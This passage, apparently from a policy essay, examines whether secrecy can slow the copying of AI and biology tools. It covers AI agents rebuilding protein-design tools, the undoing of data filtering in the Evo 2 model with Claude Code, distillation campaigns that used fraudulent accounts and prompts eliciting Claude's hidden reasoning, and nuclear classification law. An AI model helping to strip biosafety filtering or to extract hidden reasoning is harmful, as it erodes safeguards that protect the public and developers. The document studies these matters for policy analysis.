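A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the records of all 72 attempts and looked for details the agent could not have got from the supplied material. It flagged 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, four at RFdiffusion3 and three at the closed tool. It rated the evidence as clear in seven of the flagged attempts. The team also searched the agents' code for passages of at least 25 tokens identical to the original. The overlap was largest, at 6.3 per cent on average, when Opus rebuilt ProteinMPNN from the abstract.

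This was also the study's most striking result, and Sonnet flagged all three of those attempts. An overlap of 6.3 per cent is too small to mean that Opus copied the whole program, but remembering a few design choices could have saved it a lot of trial and error. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN and little for the other two tools, but could not tell how much memorisation had raised the scores.

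The closed-source tool has no public code that a model could have memorised, but rebuilding it was the easiest of the three tasks and had the least informative measure. The study therefore has no case of a tool that was withheld, hard to build and successfully rebuilt.

When the agents had the full paper instead of only the abstract, average fidelity on ProteinMPNN rose from 84.5 to 92.2 per cent, and all four agents improved. This fits the pattern among the open replications, where more published detail went with closer copies. The gain might have been larger if the agents had never seen the paper before. The full paper made no useful difference on the closed tool, where scores were already at the ceiling, and scores for RFdiffusion3 varied too much between attempts to show any effect.

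Even the abstract named the general type of network and reported that it recovered more than half of a natural sequence. This gave an agent starting from the abstract a goal, a kind of design that had worked and a score to expect. ReproBAIT did not test agents with no description at all, which would be closer to their situation under a classification rule.

### Withheld code as a safeguard

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code is not enough to control what a tool can do, because agents can rebuild some of its functions from public descriptions if they have the training data and a computer. The need for training data matters a great deal. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an essay by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that training AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little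 as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The Protein Data Bank, which supplied its training data, cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. The agents in ReproBAIT were given data of this kind for free.

The tools were also small. A training run that takes half a day on one chip is a poor model of one that takes months on thousands of chips, so the results are better evidence about specialised scientific tools than about the leading companies' language models. They are still evidence about the cost of labour for both, since writing and debugging training code is much the same work in either case.

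Righetti and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that a safeguard may not last if it relies on coding being difficult. The safeguard in their case is data filtering, in which some developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data before releasing its weights. In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the agent Claude Code to partly undo this filtering in Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. It took one weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. Lukosiute had a published example to follow, and the improvement on sequences outside the new training data was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues thought the experiment added little risk, because other public models already did better.

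They recommend managed access, in which a developer keeps a powerful tool on its own computers and checks who its users are. ReproBAIT suggests that vetting users protects the original tool but not a copy that someone else builds. Both groups therefore also favour controls on data. Righetti and colleagues want governments to restrict new datasets on dangerous pathogens and to require companies that make DNA to screen orders. They admit that nobody knows how much a lack of data holds back harmful tools. Still, a dataset is a file that its owner can guard, like a model's weights.

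### One cryptography problem, solved twice in a day

The agents in ReproBAIT knew what they were supposed to build. In two episodes earlier in 2026, people used AI to reach a result without seeing how anyone else had done it, and in one of those episodes they didn't know anyone else was trying.

The July episode concerned unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The sender encodes a message in such a state. An attacker who intercepts it should not be able to split it into two parts that each reveal the message once the key is revealed. Researchers had set out a modern framework in 2019, but their schemes were inefficient, gave weaker security or needed extra assumptions.

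According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, a speaker raised the question in July 2026 at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. Two people in the audience took it up separately. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. This time he gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it between rounds. Amit Sahai of UCLA and Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) used the same model through software built at UCLA that has the model propose and criticise solutions.

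Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. on 23 July, and Ragavan submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Neither team knew of the other, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. They found out because one of Ananth's students, a friend of Ragavan's, heard about both proofs on the same day.

The papers established the same result. In Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, the scheme encrypts one bit in n qubits, the units of quantum information, and the chance that both of the attacker's recipients read it is at most

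1/2 + 1/2 × √(2ⁿ ÷ (4ⁿ − 1))

An attacker can always succeed half the time by sending the whole state to one recipient and letting the other guess. With 20 qubits, the success rate can't exceed about 50.05 per cent, so splitting the state gains the attacker almost nothing.

Both teams said the model had found the central ideas. Ananth and Sahai wrote that it had "generated entirely" the construction and main ideas of the proof, as quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Say New Quantum Encryption Method Can’t Be Copied* (2026). But just before posting, Ananth remembered having seen the construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year, though without a proof of the stronger security. Broadbent told Scientific American that in hindsight it was an obvious thing to look into, and that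 the answer more or less followed from the existing literature.

The teams later merged their work. In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) also credit a third group that had concurrently and independently analysed a family of schemes including theirs. Other researchers soon extended the result to messages of any length.

If Ananth and Sahai had kept their proof secret, it would have stayed secret for only one afternoon, because a second team found a similar one. Neither team needed to know that anyone had succeeded. An open question and the published literature were enough. However, the two discoveries were less independent than Fermi's and Joliot's in 1939, because both teams got the question from the same talk and put it to the same model. This made similar answers at a similar time much more likely. Ananth had half expected it, since anyone could have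 asked the same model. It is also unknown how many others tried the problem that month and failed.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

A rumour did come first in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed under these equations. Most specialists used computer simulations, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had published a different approach. They applied an outside force to the fluid and combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, their force was too irregular to meet the terms of the prize, and the remaining step was to make it smooth.

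Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had privately collaborated on that step for about a year, using several companies' models. On 15 August they succeeded for the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction. They did not publish the AI-generated proof, because they wanted to make it readable first.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had begun training an unusually capable new model four days earlier, and they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems. Some groups of agents received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that a proof would settle, while others received the versions with an outside force, which a counterexample would settle. The agents could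 run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including the Euler equations without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which persuaded the company to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and show them the Euler solution. The company also used its coding agent, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a smooth force that makes the fluid blow up. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, which confirmed it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. Company representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin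 your career?*.

Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had reached OpenAI, because almost nobody else he knew of was using an outside force and he had been putting his drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his drafts and said he got no answer. He stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone, but he called for an independent investigation.

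Buckmaster also said that OpenAI had made him two proposals and that he declined both. In the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the second, Buckmaster would write the Navier–Stokes paper alone, without Alpöge, and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. Live Science reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reports that Bubeck did apologise for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career by going public.

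OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. At first it also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a day later OpenAI told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system. Those two months include the breakthrough of 15 August, so the denial covers the drafts that would have helped most, but not the earlier part of the project. Outsiders can't check either statement without OpenAI's records.

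The proofs don't settle the matter. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, Scientific American reports. A leak would explain the similarity, but so would Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, which both sides could read and, according to Quanta Magazine, relied on heavily. The official statement of the prize problem also includes the versions with an outside force, so a company that tried every version would have come to them without a hint.

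### What the bare news gave away

The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force and thought they had an easier variant of Navier–Stokes, but they had not solved any Millennium problem. By OpenAI's account, the company also didn't learn from the rumour which problem to work on. It tried them all, used more than half of its output on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and chose where to concentrate based on its agents' own Euler result. If that account is right, the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars that week but no information about the method. Live Science quoted Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

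The rumour may not have been necessary. OpenAI had a new model that was doing exceptionally well at mathematics, and it would probably have tried the model on famous problems soon anyway. In that case, the rumour brought the result forward by days or weeks. But if the drafts did influence the model, the episode was a leak and can't show how much news alone helps.

A rumour about OpenAI's Q* project had circulated for almost ten months without leading to a rival reasoning model. The main difference from the proof is how quickly someone can act on the news and check the result. OpenAI could start thousands of agents the same day, and Lean could confirm a proof without comparing it to anyone else's. A company that hears of a new training method has to pay for a training run to test each guess about it, and a large run takes much longer than checking a proof. The 88 hours therefore greatly understate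 how long it would take to copy a training method from a rumour.

Mathematics could become much less open. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a massive AI effort (quoted by Wright). He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions altogether. After the July episode, they might also have to keep their open questions to themselves, because a question asked in a talk was enough that time.

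## What stays hard to copy once an idea is public

OpenAI's agents could check a proof in hours, but a company that learns how a competitor trained a model still has to train its own, which takes engineers, data, chips and months of waiting. Secrecy makes some of these much harder to get and doesn't affect others.

### Where the time goes

The time competitors take to match a new system has four parts: noticing that something works, finding the recipe, building the software and data it needs, and running the training. A worked example shows how these parts combine. Two of its numbers come from Epoch AI: an illustrative three months for a training run, and a tenfold gap in computing power between the leading companies and the competitors it calls "compute-poor". The other numbers are assumptions with no evidence behind them.

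Suppose a company releases a model whose final training run took three months. Competitors notice at once, because the product is on sale. One competitor has as many chips as the leader. Another has a tenth as many, so any given computation takes it ten times as long. Building takes either of them one month. If the recipe is secret, each must also run ten test experiments to find it, and each test uses 1 per cent of the computation in the leader's final run. The smaller competitor can repeat the full run or settle for one a tenth of the size, which would normally produce a weaker model.

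| Months spent | Same number of chips | A tenth of the chips, full-size run | A tenth of the chips, tenth-size run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding the recipe | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Building | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Total if the recipe is secret | 4.3 | 34 | 7 |
| Total if the recipe is public | 4 | 31 | 4 |

On these assumptions, secrecy delays the large competitor, which is the one most able to catch up, by only nine days. It delays the small one by three months, which adds little to the two and a half years a full run takes but nearly doubles the wait for a cheaper model.

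The result depends heavily on how much computation the tests take. If finding the recipe took as much as the final run, secrecy would add three months for the large competitor and thirty for the small one. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual amount, and it must vary a great deal from one method to another.

Secrecy can delay others from noticing a new method only if the company also hides the product, as OpenAI did during the ten months of rumours about Q*. Withholding code and settings can slow others' efforts to build their own version, and it caused problems for Leahy's copy of GPT-2, but secrecy cannot lengthen the training run.

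Epoch AI's essay repeats hearsay that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Nobody has confirmed this, and two weeks would have been enough for a working experiment but hardly for a finished product. But the claim fits the first column, and it is roughly what one would expect of a company with good researchers and plenty of chips.

### Computing power

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI concludes that ingenuity probably can't make up for a gap of that size, at least not fully. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more. If both companies learn to train twice as efficiently, the gap is still tenfold. The leading companies can also copy, since they read DeepSeek's papers too and have more chips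 for testing the ideas.

R1 looks like a counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. On those figures, DeepSeek matched o1 on several benchmarks with a tenth of the computation. However, the o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little computation after pretraining. R1 was also well behind o1 on factual recall. Epoch AI considers reasoning an unusually large gain in efficiency, so a competitor can't count on another like it every year.

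RoseTTAFold is a more ordinary case. Epoch AI estimates that the Washington team used about half as much computation as DeepMind used for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure of structural accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 per cent, which gives a reproduction fidelity of 89 per cent. Both scores are approximate because Epoch AI read them off a chart.

Coming up with an idea usually takes far less computation than putting it to full use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the computation behind the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the transformer, the architecture used in nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single eight-chip machine, a hundred-thousandth of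 the estimate for R1. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing equivalent calculations, though some needed a lot of hardware to test.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could still have made under a legal limit on computing. One hypothetical limit was the total computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Another was eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that AI companies use by the thousand. Either limit would have allowed about half of them. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

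The finding also suggests that methods will be hard to keep secret. In 1939, only two laboratories were pursuing the result that Szilard wanted to suppress. If one machine with eight chips is enough to find half of the important ideas, thousands of groups could find them independently.

But Barnett's figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, not the failures beforehand or the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a much larger model. They also exclude post-training and anything the closed companies invented and kept secret. They therefore omit DeepSeek's reasoning method, a post-training method that brought no meaningful improvement in the company's early trials on small models. Among the innovations that required significant computation, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will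 need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which far fewer groups can afford.

### Skill that nobody writes down

A published recipe can leave out things its authors know but have never put into words. This tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that the world could, in a sense, uninvent them. If nobody built any for two generations, the people with the skill would die, and their successors would have to work much of it out again. Their paper, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, draws on the history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers and the record of countries that tried to copy a bomb.

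The founders of Los Alamos expected an easy job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be simple once the nuclear material was available. The first plan called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, and many of them were working on engineering problems the physicists had barely considered.

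MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had enormous computer programs for simulating explosions, but insisted that the programs didn't replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument.

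Their most striking evidence is how long other countries took to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of it. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet time is a poor measure of missing skill, however, because the country had to build a plutonium industry in the ruins of a war, as both sociologists acknowledge.

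The early history of the Livermore laboratory avoids that difficulty. It opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, reports that its first two tests failed. Even here, inexperience doesn't fully explain the failures, because the new laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

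None of this conflicts with the Nth Country Experiment, which stopped at a design on paper.

Training a large model also takes practice. Meta's team had OpenAI's settings for GPT-3 and still struggled to keep its own training run going. Interviewed in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang thought that a spy who had stolen GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for months would still lack the hard-won expertise needed to run very large clusters of chips. Some of that expertise, he thought, was specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for OpenAI.

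Wang and his co-host, Alessio Fanelli, expected this kind of experience to protect the leaders for longer than it did. In the interview, published in August 2024, Wang said the gap between closed and open models was widening. DeepSeek released R1 five months later. Wang also said that researchers talk at San Francisco parties, change employers often and take what they have learned with them, which helps explain why skill spreads so easily in this field.

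Skill also turns into a product unusually fast in software. Dennis describes how laboratories first relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, work, but now buy a machine. In AI, an engineer who finds a fix can put it into code that anyone can run the same day. The Brown students relied on Grover's published code in this way to copy GPT-2. AI agents further reduce the need for experienced staff, at least for small tools like those in ReproBAIT.

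The argument from nuclear weapons therefore applies only partly to AI. It applies best to the largest training runs, where few people have hands-on experience and each mistake ties up thousands of chips.

### Data and failed experiments

A description of a method seldom includes the data needed to implement it. Competitors who read DeepSeek's R1 paper still had to collect problems and write programs to check the answers. Epoch AI expects companies that copy others to keep needing their own reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and scoring software a model practises with. Because a developer can guard these files, withholding them delays competitors more reliably than withholding the idea.

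Failed experiments are easier still to hide, because no product reveals them. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and a competitor that doesn't know which ones failed may repeat them. DeepSeek reported that tree search and scoring each step of a model's reasoning had not worked for it. A competitor that believed the report could avoid two expensive lines of research.

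It is unclear how much a full set of such reports would be worth. MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on experiments, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that they still need to explore even though they can copy. But some of those experiments must concern the companies' own ideas. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much computation goes into work that never appears in a paper.

### Chips and weapon material

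Although MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasize skill, they called control over fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs) the "most prominent barrier" to the spread of nuclear weapons up to the 1990s. By the time of its defeat in 1991, Iraq had bought a good deal of equipment but had not produced enough material for one bomb. Governments could let a lot of design knowledge become public because they still controlled fissile material, which was scarcer.

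Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border, and export controls have left Chinese companies short of them. Epoch AI expects that the gap won't narrow much for two or three years because of those controls and China's lag in making its own chips.

But chips are much harder to control. Companies need them for ordinary business, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers can smuggle them in or rent them through the cloud without the chips crossing a border. A shortage also has a milder effect, because a company with half the chips can train for twice as long or make a smaller model, whereas half the material for a bomb is not enough to build one.

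The computation needed for a given level of ability also falls as methods improve, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate Barnett cites. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in a little over two years without buying more chips, provided it learns of the better methods. If the leading companies publish less, they will keep some of each year's improvement to themselves, so secrecy and export controls can reinforce each other.

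### Distillation as a way round

Distillation lets a company use the results of someone else's training without repeating all of it. Epoch AI's evidence on the savings is patchy. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, the pretraining computation needed to reach a given score fell by orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. OLMo 3 beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe.

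The essay's weak guess is that distillation saves several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. A fourfold saving would cut the full-size run in the worked example from 30 months to seven and a half.

Distillation can work with relatively little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, while pretraining takes trillions. Smaller models lose more in the process, though, and a distilled model may do well on popular benchmarks but badly elsewhere.

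Anthropic, which has long supported export controls on advanced chips, argues that these controls also limit distillation, because large-scale distillation requires such chips. This is doubtful for simple imitation, which involves little text. It is more convincing for the rest of the work, since a distiller still needs a strong base model and often does a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards.

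### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models' abilities through about 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. Most of the alleged copying concerned programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic said resellers ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and hid the copying among ordinary customers' requests.

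According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well. This would get around Anthropic's practice of hiding Claude's raw reasoning, at least roughly, because a plausible account of the reasoning can be useful training material even if Claude didn't reason that way. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

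Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post describes these records but does not reproduce them, so outsiders cannot check the attribution themselves. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian did respond to a later accusation. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company in July 2026 of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Xian replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi-K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a new model in 15 days belonged in Guinness World Records. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims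 of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other AI specialists called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not under copyright.

Xian's reply rules out that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, because nobody could pretrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in two weeks. It doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on a few billion tokens. Fable was also available for slightly longer than Xian said, because Anthropic first released it on 9 June and withdrew it three days later on the US government's orders. The dates don't bear on the February accusation, which concerned earlier Claude models.

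China's Ministry of Commerce said the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named no American company. The statement is available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Epoch AI's essay mentions a suggestion that Anthropic had trained on text from DeepSeek's models, but only as something its author had heard.

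ThePrint reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. If the figures are right, neither the February publicity nor Anthropic's countermeasures stopped the practice.

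### What the outputs leave out

A company with billions of tokens of Claude's answers can see what good answers look like, but not which problems Anthropic trained on, how Anthropic scored the attempts, or what Anthropic tried and abandoned. The Shanghai group was in a similar position after it distilled OpenAI's o1-mini.

Epoch AI, following Nathan Lambert, doubts that distillation alone can produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task, because that usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that has worked out the method can keep improving its model without help, but one that has only copied another model's answers needs a better model to copy from. This may be why MiniMax changed targets so quickly.

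One of DeepSeek's alleged uses of Claude comes closer to acquiring a method. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and used the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek would then have run the whole process itself except for the grading. Even so, the grades would give DeepSeek Claude's judgement of each answer but not the procedure Anthropic used to train Claude to judge.

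Classifying Anthropic's training methods would not have prevented these exchanges, because they all went through a product Anthropic sells. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies could instead keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

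## How the born-secret rule works and how it failed in the Progressive case

A company that withholds its best model cannot stop others from having the same idea. The Atomic Energy Act is the only US statute that is meant to control ideas people reach independently. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret wherever it arises, even in the mind of someone who has never worked for the government. Congress passed it in August 1946, a year after the Smyth Report, and rewrote it in 1954. In 1979, the government went to court for the first time against a publisher who refused to comply.

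### What Congress made secret

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Act, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information". His committee could not make the distinction work. According to Quist, one witness testified that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946 the senators also learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, warned them that the Espionage Act did not stop private people from passing on military information they had discovered themselves.

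The committee therefore put nearly everything into a single new category, Restricted Data. Its members did not expect the secrets to last. They wrote in their report that these were matters of science and engineering "that other nations can and will discover", and that secrecy would give less protection each day. The passage appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), an inquiry into the rule and its history.

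Since 1954 the definition of Restricted Data has covered "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The 1946 version was almost the same but did not mention weapon design separately. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. It has no test of importance, so a trivial fact about a weapon is Restricted Data until someone with authority releases it.

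Information is ordinarily classified by an official's decision, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. The Act does not use the phrase "born secret" or call Restricted Data classified. It only provides for declassifying it, from which Quist infers that the data is classified from the start. Officials still have to judge whether new information fits the definition, but in law they are recognising a status it already has.

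The Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's powers over secrecy, has allowed one exception to the born-secret rule. Information about most new methods of enriching uranium is classified only once a method shows a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities, and researchers may work openly until then.

### Private people and open sources

The definition does not depend on who produced the information or where it came from. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a weapon design from library books has produced Restricted Data, just as a weapons laboratory would have. But neither version of the Act mentions private work, and the government's lawyers were uneasy about this for decades. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that Congress had probably meant to cover private work too. He suggested adding a few words to remove the doubt, but Congress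 never added them.

The question of whether the Atomic Energy Act covered private data hardly arose while the government controlled nearly all nuclear research, because its contractors accepted the secrecy rules when they took its money. Then in 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, on their own. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff eventually drafted a regulation stating explicitly that Restricted Data included the work of people who had never taken part in a government programme. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer replied that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered private data.

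The New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee thought Congress had not considered the question in 1946 or 1954, because no private research of military importance existed yet. After several more drafts, the commissioners postponed the regulation in 1969 and never issued it. Instead, they used "no-fund contracts", under which a company accepted the secrecy rules and received no money.

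The Commission usually got what it wanted by asking. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their centrifuge research at the Commission's request.

The rule drew criticism early, mainly because it covered nuclear power as well as weapons. Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, told Congress in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" unless it fell into specific categories such as weapons. In 1957 Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified that nobody outside the declassification office knew what was still secret, so outsiders dared to publish only what they knew to be stale. An advisory panel had recommended in 1956 that the rule apply only to weapons. The Commission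 replied that it did not think the rule had held back the industry, and Congress did not change the definition.

The Energy Department later limited its own use of the power. Under a 1998 regulation, privately generated information counts as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally says so in writing. The first such decision came in June 2001, on a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The Act itself requires no official decision before information is restricted. The regulation largely restores that step for private people, but the department could repeal it without asking Congress.

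### Clearances, crimes and injunctions

Access to Restricted Data normally requires a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. Under the 1954 Act, a "Q" clearance gave access to every level of secrecy and an "L" clearance only to the lowest. An outsider who works out a secret independently has no clearance to know it. Quist thinks such a person might not be allowed to keep the information. But Energy Department witnesses told the House inquiry that the Act does not prohibit mere possession.

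The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that nobody could require private citizens to submit their work for clearance. But anyone who invents something useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent on it or report it to the Department of Energy.

It is a crime to pass the information on, and the penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Under the law in 1979, people who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to life in prison. Those who only had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data for either purpose faced up to ten years. Both penalties applied even to people who had obtained the data lawfully. The weaker standard is the greater danger for a publisher, because few magazines intend to harm the country, but almost any fact about weapon design might help some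 foreign government.

The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to engage" in a violation. When that person is a publisher, the injunction is a prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication), and American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional.

### How information leaves the category, and how some of it can return

The Energy Department must keep Restricted Data under continuous review and release whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter, allowing publication only if it would not adversely affect security at all. Between 1955 and 1978 officials released a great deal, largely to promote nuclear power, and later regretted some of these releases, particularly after India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. In 1981 Congress gave the department limited powers to restrict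 information it had already declassified. The department's regulations do not apply these powers to documents already widely available, such as those in public libraries.

The Energy and Defense Departments can also transfer information to a category called Formerly Restricted Data if they agree that it mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Despite the name, this information is still classified, but military staff can see it with their ordinary clearances. The category includes old storage sites and stockpile figures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data* (2012). A similar transfer exists for information about other countries' nuclear programmes.

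These transfers used to be irreversible. In August 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu wrote to Congress that some Formerly Restricted Data included sensitive design information that needed the stricter protection, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reported. Congress agreed in December 2012, and the change took effect the following month.

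Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the two departments can now jointly return weapon design information to the stricter category. They must find that the original reason for moving it out of that category no longer applies or has weakened, that the stricter category suits it better, and that the return serves national security. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can do the same with foreign information.

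The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* pointed out that the amendment made almost no difference to the public, who could not see the information in either category. The amendment does not let the government make published information secret again.

### Howard Morland's article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had commissioned it. Morland and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and gave the public a false sense of security.

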